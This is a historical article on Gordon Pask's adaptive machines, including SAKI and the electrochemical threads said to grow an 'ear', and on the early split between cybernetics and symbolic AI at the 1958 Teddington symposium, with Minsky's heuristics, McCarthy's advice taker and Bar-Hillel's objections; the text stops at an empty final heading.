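# Gordon Pask and the split between cybernetics and symbolic AI in the late 1950s

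## Research on thinking machines up to the Teddington symposium of 1958

Gordon Pask (1928–1996) was a British cybernetician who invented machines that adapted to their users. In November 1958, at a symposium in Teddington, near London, he showed a machine that grew its own metal connections. Two American mathematicians, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, spoke at the same meeting about programs that would let a digital computer solve problems and reason. Pask's work came out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Minsky and McCarthy helped to found symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from programs that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. The two approaches separated in the years that followed, and historians disagree about why. In 1958 the separation had barely begun, and researchers from both still published in the same books and spoke at the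 same meetings.

### Feedback and self-organization

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named cybernetics in a 1948 book. The field's central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its action and uses the measurement to correct what it does next. The usual example is a room thermostat, which switches the heater on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off once the room is warmer. It can correct for a change in the weather or an open window without detecting either directly, because both affect the temperature it measures. Wiener and his collaborators argued that the same description fits a gun tracking an aircraft and a hand reaching for a glass, so engineers and physiologists were in effect studying one subject.

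A thermostat has a single fixed rule, however. If an electrician wires it backwards, it will go on heating a hot room. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, wanted a machine that could recover from that kind of fault by itself, and in 1948 he built one, the homeostat. It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position set the current that the unit sent to the others. The incoming currents moved each magnet, so a push on one unit disturbed all four. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, the magnets either settled back to the middle or moved to the end of their travel.

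Ashby then added a second, slower loop. When a magnet strayed beyond fixed limits, a relay moved a switch in that unit to the next of 25 positions, each of which gave the connections new values that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. If the magnet strayed again, the switch moved on. The four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, and the homeostat stepped through them blindly until it reached one that kept every magnet within its limits. Ashby could reverse a connection or tie two of the magnets together, and the machine would usually find a new stable arrangement.

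Ashby's homeostat showed self-organization on a small scale. A self-organizing system's structure forms through interaction among its parts and with its surroundings, without a full design in advance. Ashby chose the units, the limits and the 25 positions, but not the wiring that the homeostat ended up with. Since the machine was selecting from arrangements he had supplied, one can reasonably ask how much organizing it did.

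Blind selection also scales badly. If each unit has an even chance of being stable at any given setting, and all of them must be stable at once, ten units need about a thousand tries on average (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and a hundred units need about 10³⁰. Ashby knew of this problem and argued that a large adaptive system has to consist of loosely joined parts, which can settle one at a time.

### Heuristic programs

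The Americans who wanted to program intelligence into computers faced the same difficulty of having far too many possibilities to try, but they dealt with it differently. In 1955 McCarthy, then at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, drew up a proposal for a summer study of "artificial intelligence" with Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. The proposal contains the earliest known use of the phrase. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposed topics included brain models in the form of networks of nerve cells. Rochester, who had helped to design IBM's 701 computer, had used computers to simulate such networks and test theories in neurophysiology. The study took place in the summer of 1956, with people coming and going, and a list of participants kept by one of them,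 Ray Solomonoff, includes Ashby.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to Dartmouth the nearest thing to a working example. With the programmer Cliff Shaw they had written the Logic Theory Machine, a program that looked for proofs in elementary logic. Its material was a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had derived mathematics from logical axioms. The program started from the statement to prove and worked backwards, mainly in these ways:

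- By substitution, it looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would turn into the target if one replaced its variables or rewrote its connectives according to their definitions.
- By detachment, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", where B was the target, and then took A as its new problem.
- By chaining, when the target was "A implies C" and it already had "A implies B", it took "B implies C" as its new problem.

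The proof of an early theorem in the chapter, "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", shows how substitution works. It starts from the axiom "(A or A) implies A". Replacing A with not-p gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". *Principia* defines "x implies y" as "not-x or y", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem.

A program could in principle find a proof by generating every valid proof from the axioms, shortest first, until it reached the target theorem. It would eventually reach any provable theorem, but the number of proofs grows so fast with their length that the search would take too long to be practical. The Logic Theory Machine tried only steps that seemed likely to lead to a proof. One test compared the structure of a known theorem with that of the target, and dropped the known theorem if the two were too different. This test sometimes discarded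 a theorem that the proof needed. Any heuristic program runs this kind of risk, because it follows rules of thumb that usually, but not always, shorten the search for a solution. Even so, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter.

The Logic Theory Machine and the homeostat differ in how they search and in whether they contain a statement of the problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote out the problem, the axioms and the permitted steps in symbols, and they could print a record of how the program had reached its result. The homeostat has magnets, limits and currents but no statement of its problem, and it has "solved" the problem when the magnets settle.

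Cybernetics and symbolic AI were not yet fully separate schools in these years, and the label "symbolic AI" came later. In 1958 researchers used the terms "artificial intelligence" and "heuristic programming", which covered a wide range of work. In his later survey of heuristic programming, Minsky divided its problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, and cyberneticians worked on at least two of those. Several researchers also used digital computers to simulate networks that learned, so the use of computers did not separate the two groups.

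### The symposium at Teddington

The National Physical Laboratory, a British government laboratory where Alan Turing had designed a computer in the 1940s, held its symposium on the "Mechanisation of Thought Processes" from 24 to 27 November 1958. The following week, *Machines with Experience* in Time reported that psychologists, neurophysiologists and linguists had joined mathematicians and physicists there to look for ways to make computers more than "half-witted prodigies". History of Information titles its entry on the meeting *The First International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence*. That description is defensible if Dartmouth counts as a workshop rather than a symposium, but it makes the programme sound narrower than it was.

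Her Majesty's Stationery Office published the proceedings in 1959, in two volumes totaling nearly 1,000 pages. They include the discussions that followed the papers, which makes them the best evidence of what the speakers thought of one another. The discussions are not a verbatim record. The organizers sent Christopher Strachey, a British computer scientist who took part, transcripts of his remarks to correct before publication. The transcripts survive among his papers, and the Bodleian Libraries' catalogue entry, *Symposium on the Mechanization of Thought Processes, 1958-1959*, describes them as "heavily amended and annotated". Other speakers presumably had the same chance to revise their remarks.

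The opening session, on general principles, put the approaches side by side. According to the contents list in the Science Museum Group's *Proceedings of National Physical Laboratory Symposium 'Mechanisation of Thought Processes' Volume 1*, the papers came in this order:

| Speaker | Background | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin Minsky | Mathematician, MIT | Some methods of artificial intelligence and heuristic programming |
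| Donald MacKay | Physicist working on the brain, London | Operational aspects of intellect |
| John McCarthy | Mathematician, MIT | Programs with common sense |
| W. Ross Ashby | Psychiatrist, builder of the homeostat | The mechanism of habituation |
| Albert Uttley | National Physical Laboratory | Conditional probability computing in a nervous system |

These five had all contributed to the same volume, *Automata Studies*, which McCarthy and Shannon edited in 1956. Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on networks of artificial neurons.

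The rest of the programme is just as hard to sort into camps. Grace Hopper and John Backus spoke in a session on automatic programming, where Backus reported on the programming language FORTRAN. In the speech recognition session, Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting its connections, and Oliver Selfridge presented Pandemonium, a scheme in which many simple pattern detectors compete. The Science Museum Group's entry for the second volume lists the physiologist Horace Barlow and Warren McCulloch under implications for biology. McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described nerve cells as logical elements in 1943. The shared programme shows only that the organizers thought these people had something to discuss, which was not a strange thing to think in 1958.

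Pask spoke in Session 4B, which covered implications for industry. The earlier papers dealt with automation in the law, the mechanization of literature searching, and how much administration a machine could do. His paper, "Physical analogues to the growth of a concept", was the last of the seven and had no obvious connection with the others. It runs to 46 pages in print, and he also presented the work as a lecture-demonstration with the apparatus.

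### Pask and his keyboard trainer

Pask was thirty. He had studied geology and mining engineering before taking a degree in natural sciences at Cambridge, where he was at least as well known for his work in musical theatre. In 1953 he founded a small company, System Research Ltd, with Elizabeth Poole, whom he later married, and Robin McKinnon-Wood, a friend from Cambridge. By 1958 he was also a consultant on teaching machines to Solartron, a British electronics firm.

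Pask's first adaptive machine, Musicolour, originated in the theatre. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, a chapter on his early career, describes it as a "sound-actuated interactive light show". The machine turned features of a musician's sound into coloured light, and performer and machine each changed in response to the other. If the musician kept repeating the same kind of phrase, the lights responded less and less, which pushed the musician to try something else.

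The same arrangement was used commercially in SAKI, the self-adaptive keyboard instructor. SAKI trained operators of the Hollerith key punch, which offices used to record data as holes in cards. Horwood's *Does interactivity require multimedia?* dates the design to 1955 and the version for Solartron to 1957. Time's *Electronic Schoolteacher* reported on a machine by Pask and McKinnon-Wood at the Physical Society in London and listed its uses as teaching typing and the operation of radar equipment.

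The fullest early description of what it was like to use SAKI comes from *Cybernetics and Management* (1959) by Stafford Beer, which Audrey Watters quotes at length in Hack Education (2015). The trainee sat at a punch with blank keys, facing a small window and a panel of red lights laid out like the keyboard. Training then went as follows:

1. A digit appeared in the window, and a bright light on the panel showed where its key was.
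2. The trainee pressed a key. The machine registered whether it was the right one and how long the response had taken, and it kept a separate running measure for each digit.
3. If the trainee was doing well on the 7, say, the next 7 came with less time to respond and a dimmer light. With further improvement the light for 7 stopped coming on at all.
4. If the 3 was causing trouble, 3s came up more often, with more time to respond, and the light stayed bright.
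5. If the trainee slipped back on a digit that had been going well, the machine reversed its changes. The digit returned slowly and the light came on again.
6. Once the single digits were secure, the machine moved on to short runs of digits and then to longer ones.

Pask explained in a 1958 article why he built SAKI this way. He argued that "difficulty" has meaning only in relation to a particular trainee. A scale averaged over many people may be wrong for every one of them, and what one person finds hard now may be easy a few minutes later. A designer therefore cannot set the right level of difficulty in advance, and the machine has to find it by measuring. In his patent application, Pask added that an operator who gets material too slowly, or with too much prompting, becomes bored, while one who gets it too fast gives up. The measuring was meant to keep the trainee between these extremes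 as the trainee's skill changed.

This is feedback as in a thermostat, except that the thing being controlled was itself learning. It also set SAKI apart from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's teaching machines, which took every pupil through the same fixed sequence in steps so small that pupils would rarely make a mistake.

It is less certain how well SAKI taught. Pask, its inventor, claimed some 25 years later that 35 minutes of practice each working day would bring a beginner to 7,000 key depressions an hour in four to five weeks. He put the saving in training time at 30 to 50 per cent, though he called that figure "slightly arcane". Sources also disagree about sales. Watters gives about 50 machines, after Pask's side sold the manufacturing rights in 1961, while Horwood, whose firm distributed a later version of SAKI, repeats a report that Solartron alone sold more than 200. Beer, a close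 collaborator and admirer of Pask's, thought it "possibly the first truly cybernetic device" to reach the market as a useful product.

By the autumn of 1958 Pask was working on both teaching machines and growth. *Gordon Pask Publications* (2023) lists two papers he gave that year at the international congress of cybernetics in Namur, Belgium, one on teaching machines and one called "The Growth Process in the Cybernetic Machine". SAKI did not grow. It could change its pace, its prompting and its choice of digits, but Pask and his colleagues had picked those quantities and built the circuits that measured them. If something else about the trainee had turned out to matter, such as posture, SAKI could not have detected it until an engineer added a part. Pask intended the machine he took to Teddington to grow such parts for itself.

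## Pask's paper and his machine that grew metal threads

In *Physical Analogues to the Growth of a Concept* (1959), the paper he gave at Teddington, Pask discussed the observer before the machine. He argued that people attribute thinking to things they can interact with, as a rider does to a horse. He used the growing machine as an example of a physical system that someone could interact with in this way. At least one researcher on the programming side knew of the paper, since the American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum had a manuscript copy, now held with his papers at Stanford University.

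### Two kinds of observer

An external observer describes a system while trying not to affect it, as an astronomer does with a planet. A participant observer can make sense of a system only by interacting with it, and so changes it. Pask used the term "assemblage" for the physical collection of elements in which structure grows, and "E relation" for the relation in which a participant observer comes to attribute concept formation to an assemblage. Nobody can therefore find out whether an assemblage has formed a concept just by inspecting its parts, because the attribution depends on the history of interaction between the observer and the assemblage.

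Pask developed a similar distinction, between a "specialized observer" and a "natural historian", in *The Natural History of Networks* (1960), which he presented at an American conference on self-organizing systems in May 1959. The specialized observer keeps to one reference frame, meaning a body of knowledge with a common language, such as physics, which determines what is worth measuring. This approach works for a gas, whose pressure, temperature and volume all belong to the same frame and obey a law that does not change during the experiment. It works badly for training an elephant, because the trainer alternates between feeding and coaxing it, and no single theory covers both. The trainer learns how to get the elephant onto its hind legs without learning how elephants work.

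To judge his progress, the trainer can start by guessing which of his actions are equivalent for the animal and which of its responses mean the same thing. If the guesses are good, equivalent actions will bring equivalent responses. He then revises the guesses so that this holds for as many actions and responses as possible. Pask expressed the idea in symbols but called the mathematics tentative.

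The standard measures how well the two parties interact, not what either has learned. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to small movements its questioners made unknowingly. The interaction had been excellent, but the questioners were wrong about what the horse was doing. Pfungst discovered this by changing one condition at a time, including whether the questioner knew the answer, which is much closer to how a specialized observer works.

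### Condition 8

One of Pask's requirements for the assemblage, which he called Condition 8, was that no element should have a function fixed in advance. Engineers normally want each part to have a fixed function. Pask's example was a valve, or vacuum tube, which should take an electrical input and put out an amplified copy. If it also responds to temperature or vibration, it is to that extent a bad valve. A designer who rejects such parts gets a machine that is easy to follow, but gives up anything the machine might have done with the unwanted responses.

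Pask held that the learning machines of Uttley and MacKay, both speakers in the opening session, did not meet this condition. Uttley's machine counted how often its input signals occurred together and used the counts to estimate how likely one signal was, given the others. The counts changed with experience, but the function of the counting units did not. MacKay had proposed a feedback device that learned by making trials. In 1960 Pask described its connections as fixed, so it could approach only one final state.

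Condition 8 leaves some room for computers. Pask accepted that a process that creates new elements is equivalent to one that activates elements from a large existing stock. Where this was feasible, one could program it, and he gave Selfridge's Pandemonium as an example. But he cautioned that a growing system, left to itself, would keep expanding, so the equivalence required an unlimited stock of components.

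A simulation also leaves things out, because whoever simulates a metal thread has to decide whether it can vibrate, or react to acid or a magnet. A real thread does these things whether or not anyone has thought of them, and Pask argued that a self-organizing system may use any of them. He reported that his network developed at least two ways for its parts to inhibit one another, one by draining the local energy supply and another through a specific connection. A natural historian would see these as the same behaviour, but an engineer would have to describe them as separate mechanisms and might not have included both in a simulation.

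### How the threads grew

Pask put small platinum electrodes in a dish of water containing dissolved ferrous sulphate, an iron salt, and connected them to a supply of limited current. Iron came out of solution at a negative electrode and built up into a thread along the line where the current was greatest. Metal conducts much better than the solution, so each thread acted as an extension of its electrode and changed the path of the current that would build the next thread. Acid around a thread tended to dissolve it, so the thread lasted only as long as it carried enough current to replace the iron it was losing.

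The limited supply made the threads compete. Pask wrote θ for the current fed into the network. If i₁, i₂ and so on are the average currents through n separate threads, then

i₁ + i₂ + … + iₙ ≤ θ

with any remainder passing through the solution alone. To take invented figures, suppose that a thread needs 2 milliamperes to survive. A supply of 10 milliamperes can then keep at most five threads going, and a sixth can establish itself only if one of the others dissolves. If the experimenter raises the supply to 14 milliamperes, there is room for seven. This was how Pask rewarded the machine: he gave it more current to build with, and did not specify what it should build. Competition was not the only outcome, since neighbouring threads that were unstable on their own could merge into one that lasted.

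In the version Pask described in 1960, each amplifier had its own electrode and a small store of energy. When it discharged, it sent out direct current, which built thread, and an alternating signal, which could travel along existing threads and set off other amplifiers. The existing threads therefore influenced where new ones would form. An amplifier that discharged too often ran down its part of the supply and became less effective.

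Pask distinguished two ways of limiting the current. If the total is fixed for the whole network, the network is a learning machine of definite capacity. If each unit of volume has its own limit, a group of amplifiers can get more current by extending its connections into new territory, so the amplifiers benefit from cooperating. Only the second arrangement was self-organizing in his sense, because nobody could say beforehand how large the active part would become.

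Pask illustrated the growth of a forked thread in stages, using electrodes that he labelled d, e and f:

1. With d and e switched on, a thread grew between them by trial and error. Nearly all the fine shoots at its tip came to nothing.
2. Pask introduced f as well, and the thread could fork.
3. With only d and e on again, the thread continued to develop, but its shape still showed the effect of f.
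4. After a break in the thread, with only d and f on, it regrew along both branches. If there had been no thread in the dish, the same current would have built a path between d and f alone.

The last stage is the important one for Pask's argument. The electrodes stayed in the same places throughout, but the result depended on what had happened earlier as well as on which electrodes were on.

A broken thread repaired itself as metal built up on the relatively negative side of the break and dissolved from the relatively positive side. Since the same current crossed both faces, iron would have left one about as fast as it arrived at the other. The gap should therefore have moved along the thread towards the positive electrode, closing only when the new metal reached the platinum, which does not dissolve. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* describes the gap as moving from the anode (the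 positive electrode) to the cathode, which is hard to reconcile with Pask's account.

The same chapter describes a simple kind of memory. If Pask redistributed the current after a network had settled, a different network slowly formed, and if he restored the original distribution, the first one tended to return. The longer the first network had been stable, the more slowly it broke down and the faster it came back. But many physical systems keep this sort of record, such as a stream that cuts a channel which later water follows. To justify talking about concepts, Pask needed the network to acquire an ability that his arrangement of electrodes had not given it.

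### The evidence for an ear

At Teddington, Pask reported that threads became sensitive to vibration when he rewarded them appropriately. The paper gives no number of trials and no success rate, so readers could not judge how often this happened.

Pask did explain how it could happen. A thread is slightly sensitive to many kinds of disturbance from the start. If vibration slightly changes the state of one region at the edge of the network, the experimenter can supply more current whenever such a change follows a vibration. The current lets that region grow and duplicate itself, so the next vibration has a larger effect. Changes that bring no extra current mostly don't last. Pask compared this process, which needs no component designed as a microphone, to natural selection.

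Pask gave the fullest contemporary statement about an "ear" in reply to McCarthy, who chaired his session in May 1959. McCarthy asked whether he had tried other stimuli, such as pH (acidity). According to the discussion printed with the 1960 paper, Pask replied that they had made an ear and a magnetic receptor. The ear could distinguish a frequency of about 50 cycles per second from one of about 100. Training took roughly half a day, and once the network could recognize sound at all, it learned to separate the two tones more quickly. He said it looked rather like an ear, with a gap in the threads containing fibrils that resonated with the sound. He could offer nothing more detailed than "this qualitative assertion".

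In recollections published in 2001 and retold in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, Stafford Beer described an earlier success, on a night in 1956 or 1957. He and Pask had been cutting threads and watching them regrow, and they wanted to see whether a network could adapt to something more radical. They lowered a microphone from an upstairs window towards Baker Street to pick up the dawn traffic. Beer leaned out while Pask watched the cell and announced, "It's growing an ear." Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded it. The account relies on one man's memory of a night more than forty years earlier. Traffic noise is also a poor test signal, because nobody controls when it starts and stops.

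The chapter is less reliable on the source of the figures. It credits the two tones to the Teddington paper and cites page 262 for Pask's comments on the device. But *Gordon Pask Publications* lists the Teddington paper at pages 877 to 922, and the quoted comments are in the discussion at the 1959 conference. The chapter also says Pask grew a network sensitive to pH. McCarthy had asked about this, but Pask's reply mentioned only the ear and the magnetic receptor.

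Later writers have made large claims for the ear. Cariani (1995), in *To Grow An Ear*, the announcement of a talk, described it as a device that evolved from scratch the ability to detect and distinguish sounds. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, called it the first physical device to have built its sensors by a process like evolution, and knew of only one other, their own circuit. The two accounts are not independent, because Jon Bird, who also co-wrote the chapter on Pask's machines, first heard of Pask through Cariani's research.

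Sound could quite plausibly affect the current. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell transmitted speech with a wire that vibrated in dilute acid and so varied the resistance of a circuit. It is much less clear that reward produced the sensitivity. Threads respond slightly to vibration anyway, so a good test would include measurements from before and after training, and a second set of networks that received the same extra current at times unrelated to the sound. It would also check that the threads were detecting sound and not electrical interference, which nearby equipment can produce at 50 cycles per second, the frequency of the British mains, and at twice that frequency. Bird and Layzell's circuit, for example, had come to use radio waves from a nearby computer.

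No published replication has settled the matter. In 2008 *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* reported a lack of clear experimental details and no known independent replication. Filip (2021), in *A Natural History of Networks / SoftMachine*, presented an electrochemical performance by Ralf Baecker as informed by Pask's experiments, but the performance is an artwork and does not test the claim. Pask probably saw networks respond to sound, since he said so within a few years to an audience that could question him. The evidence does not show how reliably they responded, or that they had learned to.

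### MacKay's objections

In the discussion at Teddington, MacKay raised practical objections, including that the apparatus was sensitive to knocks. This is normally a serious fault in a controller, since a passing lorry might change its state. Pask, however, thought the machine could grow an ear because of this sensitivity. He wrote in 1960 that a disturbance which brought no reward would come to have little effect on the system. This answers MacKay only if the training works, and the machine would still have to withstand knocks during training.

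MacKay also objected that the threads made little difference to the impedance, a circuit's opposition to an alternating signal. If so, they could do little to direct signals from one electrode to another. In his later account, Pask describes the threads as having very low resistance, but he also describes the solution as moderately conductive, and a thread changes the impedance less when the solution around it already conducts. Amplifiers can magnify a small change, but they also magnify unwanted ones. Measuring the impedance with and without a thread would have settled the question.

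His remaining objection was that one should understand a device before using it. Pask thought this was too much to require. In the 1959 discussion he called the natural historian's approach a compromise for observers who cannot find out everything. He argued that one can say precisely how to interact with a system without being able to say how it works. People use dogs and elephants this way. But an elephant trainer can draw on what others have learned from many elephants. Each network of threads had its own history, so experience with one might be a poor guide to the next.

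The objection matters more for the uses Pask had in mind. He conceded that metal threads had few practical applications, but he imagined other materials, sold "by the cubic foot", that would grow into a control mechanism inside a chemical reactor, perhaps on the surface of the catalyst. The mechanism would develop its own sensors, and nobody could point to the part that measured acidity. An operator could know that it had kept the reaction steady so far, but to predict what it would do under new conditions, he would need the kind of understanding MacKay was asking for.

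## The case for programs and the dispute over machine learning at Teddington

A program partly meets MacKay's demand that people understand a device before they use it, because its programmer has written down every rule it follows. Minsky's paper, the first of the symposium, was about choosing such rules for problems that nobody yet had a practical way to solve. In the third paper, McCarthy wanted a program that people could improve by telling it things.

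### Minsky's geometry example

Minsky treated problem-solving as a search among possible steps. Suppose a proof takes eight steps, with ten candidates for each. A program that tries everything faces 10⁸, or 100 million, sequences. A heuristic that rules out eight of the ten candidates at each step leaves 2⁸, or 256. Subgoals reduce the search by dividing it. If the program correctly guesses a statement halfway through the proof, it can search for the four steps to that statement and then for the four from there to the target, which is at most 10⁴ + 10⁴, or 20,000, sequences.

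His example was the theorem that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles. Call the triangle ABC, with AB equal to AC. The program has to prove that the angle at B equals the angle at C, and it works backwards:

1. One way to show that two angles are equal is to show that they are corresponding parts of congruent triangles, meaning triangles of the same size and shape. The new subgoal is to find two such triangles, one containing each angle.
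2. The figure has only one triangle, but one can read it in two orders, as ABC or as ACB. The program tries to match the first reading with the second.
3. Two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. AB equals AC, AC equals AB, and the angle at A equals itself.
4. The triangles are therefore congruent, and the angle at B corresponds to the angle at C.

School textbooks usually add a line from A to the base and compare the two halves. A program that tries the existing figure before adding lines first finds the shorter proof, which compares the triangle with its own mirror image. This proof is usually credited to Pappus of Alexandria in the fourth century, but the rules above include nothing about mirror images. Fixed rules can thus lead to a result that their author did not put in. This matters for any comparison with Pask, who wanted a machine whose abilities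 its designer had not specified.

However, Minsky had worked the example only by hand. A person following rules on paper tends to skip hopeless branches without noticing, while a program needs a rule for each thing it skips. The example shows that the rules are sufficient for the proof, but it is weaker evidence that a computer would have found the proof in a reasonable time.

### Minsky's view of networks

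Minsky discussed self-organizing networks at two points in the paper. He accepted that they could learn simple things, but he thought sophisticated behaviour would need hierarchies of concepts, in which later concepts build on earlier ones. He thought the theory of such hierarchies might resemble the theory of symbolic programs. If so, a researcher who wanted to understand intelligence could work on the programs directly and leave the networks for later.

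The need for hierarchies is easy to defend. Ashby had already divided adaptive systems into loosely joined parts because of his calculation about large homeostats, and a hierarchy of concepts is another way to avoid solving everything at once. In their most impressive result, Pask's threads had come to distinguish two tones, and he had no example of a network using one distinction it had learned to form another.

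The argument from there to symbolic programs is weaker. The same theory can describe two systems at one level even if they have little in common below it. A good account of strategy in checkers applies to a human champion and to a program, but it does not explain how to build either. So even if Minsky was right about the theory, a network might still have been the better way to acquire the hierarchy.

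Later work supports this in part. Researchers who trained many-layered neural networks on photographs in the 2010s found that the early layers responded to edges and the later ones to textures and parts of objects. Nobody had listed those features in advance, though the researchers had chosen the layers and the learning rule and supplied a huge number of labelled examples. The theory of heuristic programs had contributed little to the result. Minsky seems to have been right about hierarchy but too quick to suppose that its theory would look like his own subject, though he said only that it might.

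### Why McCarthy wanted a program that could be told things

*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) also started from learning, with the stated aim of making programs that learn from experience as well as people do. The best existing example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM, which adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position and remembered games to avoid repeating a losing line. Samuel had anticipated both kinds of change. McCarthy doubted that any existing or proposed scheme could discover something as abstract as the "opposition", a principle for working out which player will be forced to give way.

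In principle, a machine could arrive at any behaviour by generating behaviours at random and trying them out. McCarthy mentioned three ways to represent them: nerve nets, Turing machines (simple mathematical models of a computer) and ordinary computer programs. In all three, he argued, interesting behaviours are extremely rare among the possible ones, and a change that a person would describe as small may need a large and complicated change in the representation. He compared this to storing an animal's heredity as a set of blueprints. A random alteration to a blueprint would usually produce a wart, parts that do not meet, or a drawing that nobody could build from.

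McCarthy thought the problem could be solved, since evolution had evidently solved it, but he admitted that he found it hard to see how genes represent so many useful changes by small alterations. This is a fair criticism of random variation in nerve nets. It applies less obviously to Pask's threads, because metal grows a little at a time and a thread that is slightly sensitive to vibration can become more so. Pask had no evidence, however, that such growth could ever produce an abstraction like the opposition.

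McCarthy listed five features that a system would need if it was to evolve human intelligence:

- It must be able to represent every behaviour.
- Interesting changes in behaviour must have simple expressions.
- Everything except the most routine behaviour must be open to improvement, including the means of improvement.
- It needs some idea of partial success, because clear successes are too rare on hard problems.
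- It must be able to create subroutines and use them as units.

His own work concentrated on the second, and he based it on the principle that a program can learn only what it could have been told. The early versions would not learn from experience. Once people could tell the program how to improve, they might be able to tell it how to learn.

The principle is plausible for the opposition in checkers, which people do pass on in words, but it fails for skills. A child learns to ride a bicycle without being able to use a description of how to do it, and the operators SAKI trained gained much of their speed in the same way. Pask mostly worked on this kind of learning, whereas McCarthy had picked out the kind that can be put into sentences.

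### The advice taker and the trip to the airport

McCarthy's proposed program, the advice taker, would store sentences in a formal logical language and deduce conclusions from them. If a conclusion was an instruction, the program would carry it out. The Logic Theory Machine represented theorems in symbols, but its heuristics were built into the program, so changing one meant reprogramming it. McCarthy wanted to express heuristics in the formal language too, so that a person could add to them without knowing how the program worked. By his definition, a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knows and is told.

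In McCarthy's example, a man is sitting at his desk at home and wants to go to the airport. His car is at home too. McCarthy gave the program sixteen premises, which cover:

- **Places:** I am at the desk, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are in the county. If x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z.
- **Movement:** one can walk between two points within a walkable place, and drive between two points within a drivable one if one is in the car and the car is at the starting point. Home is walkable and the county is drivable. Whoever goes somewhere is then there.
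- **The goal:** I want to be at the airport.
- **Action in general:** three rules about what actions bring about, which would serve for almost any problem of this kind.

The rule for walking is that if x is walkable, y and z are both in x, and I am at y, then I can walk from y to z. If x is home, y is the desk and z is the car, the conditions hold, so I can walk from the desk to the car. The rule for driving works in the same way, with the county as x, and requires me to be in the car already. One of the general rules then joins the two actions into a plan that ends at the airport. The last premise is that if a plan would bring about something I want, I should do its first step. The program deduces the instruction do(go(desk, car, walking)), which starts the walk.

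This deduction is short because somebody has already chosen the right sixteen premises. A machine with ordinary human knowledge would have to find them among everything else in its memory, and McCarthy thought any intelligence the program had would lie in choosing them. His tentative solution was to give each object a "property list" of what was known about it. The program would first look for anything listed under the exact goal, being at the airport. If it found nothing, it would look under the general problem of getting somewhere, which would supply the rules for walking and driving and an instruction to find out where it was. It would find the general rules about action under the still broader heading of wanting anything at all.

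The program would then work upwards from the desk and from the airport until the two searches met at the county. The driving rule would require being in the car, which would become a new subgoal and lead to the walking rule. McCarthy had not worked out the standing instructions for running the search, and hoped to formalize the heuristics in another paper before programming began.

### Bar-Hillel's objections

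Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician who had worked on machine translation, opened the discussion by saying the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which the statistician I. J. Good had recently proposed. He then went through the example and raised objections, some much stronger than others.

Bar-Hillel's objection to "at" was minor. McCarthy's rule said that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Bar-Hillel took "at" to mean something like "right next to", which would make the rule false, since a chain of neighbours would put everything next to everything else. McCarthy replied that he had meant the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it, and the rule is true of that relation.

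Bar-Hillel also denied that "walk to your car" could follow from the premises in any serious sense, since a taxi might be cheaper or one might cancel the flight. He was wrong about the logic, because the last premise says to take the first step of any plan that would work, and the conclusion follows from it. But that premise is a bad one. If someone added the facts about taxis, the program could deduce both that it should call a taxi and that it should walk to the car, with no way to choose between them. If someone told it that the car had a flat tyre, it could still deduce that it should walk to the car, because in ordinary deduction a new premise never cancels a conclusion. McCarthy accepted that he could not guarantee the premises and intended only the logic to be faultless.

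McCarthy did not reply directly to the complaint that the example left out time. The omission is serious because one premise states that the car is at home without saying when, and that premise still holds after the drive. The program could then deduce that the man, who is in the car, is both at home and at the airport. McCarthy later revised the example in *Axioms for the airport problem* (1983), where the man is at his desk in a situation labelled s₀ and wants, in that same situation, to be at the airport. The label allows different facts to hold in a later situation. It is not enough to show whether he will catch his plane, which was also part of Bar-Hillel's complaint.

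For Bar-Hillel, the "decisive question" was how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out those that matter. He did not believe that any program could divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones for whatever problem it was given. He thought this was 10¹⁰ orders of magnitude harder than Newell and Simon's problem, though the figure should probably not be taken literally.

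McCarthy replied to a related point, Bar-Hillel's question about why the paper made so much of the premises already being in memory. He said he wanted to rule out cheating with ready-made sentences such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". For n places in the county there would be n(n − 1)/2 such sentences, or 499,500 for a thousand places, and people plainly don't remember them all. That is a good reason to store general rules, but it doesn't explain how to find the right one. The paper's filing system was the only answer offered, and its hardest parts were missing.

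The two men did agree that a practical version would have to be more complicated. McCarthy thought the small example contained all the conceptual difficulties, so anyone who solved them there could scale up easily, while Bar-Hillel thought the difficulties came with the scale. Bar-Hillel had the better case on relevance, since there is almost nothing to sort through among sixteen premises. McCarthy's approach was still a reasonable way to start, because nobody could have learned much about programmed reasoning by beginning with a million facts.

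Selfridge attacked the paper from the opposite side. He thought it was nonsense to treat deductive logic as something sacred to be borrowed. He argued that people had to put logic together like anything else, whereas McCarthy assumed it from the start. He considered a program good if its author could keep changing it until it worked. When Bar-Hillel objected that this did not defend faultless deduction, Selfridge answered, "I am not defending his programme, I am only defending him."

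### What was running in November 1958

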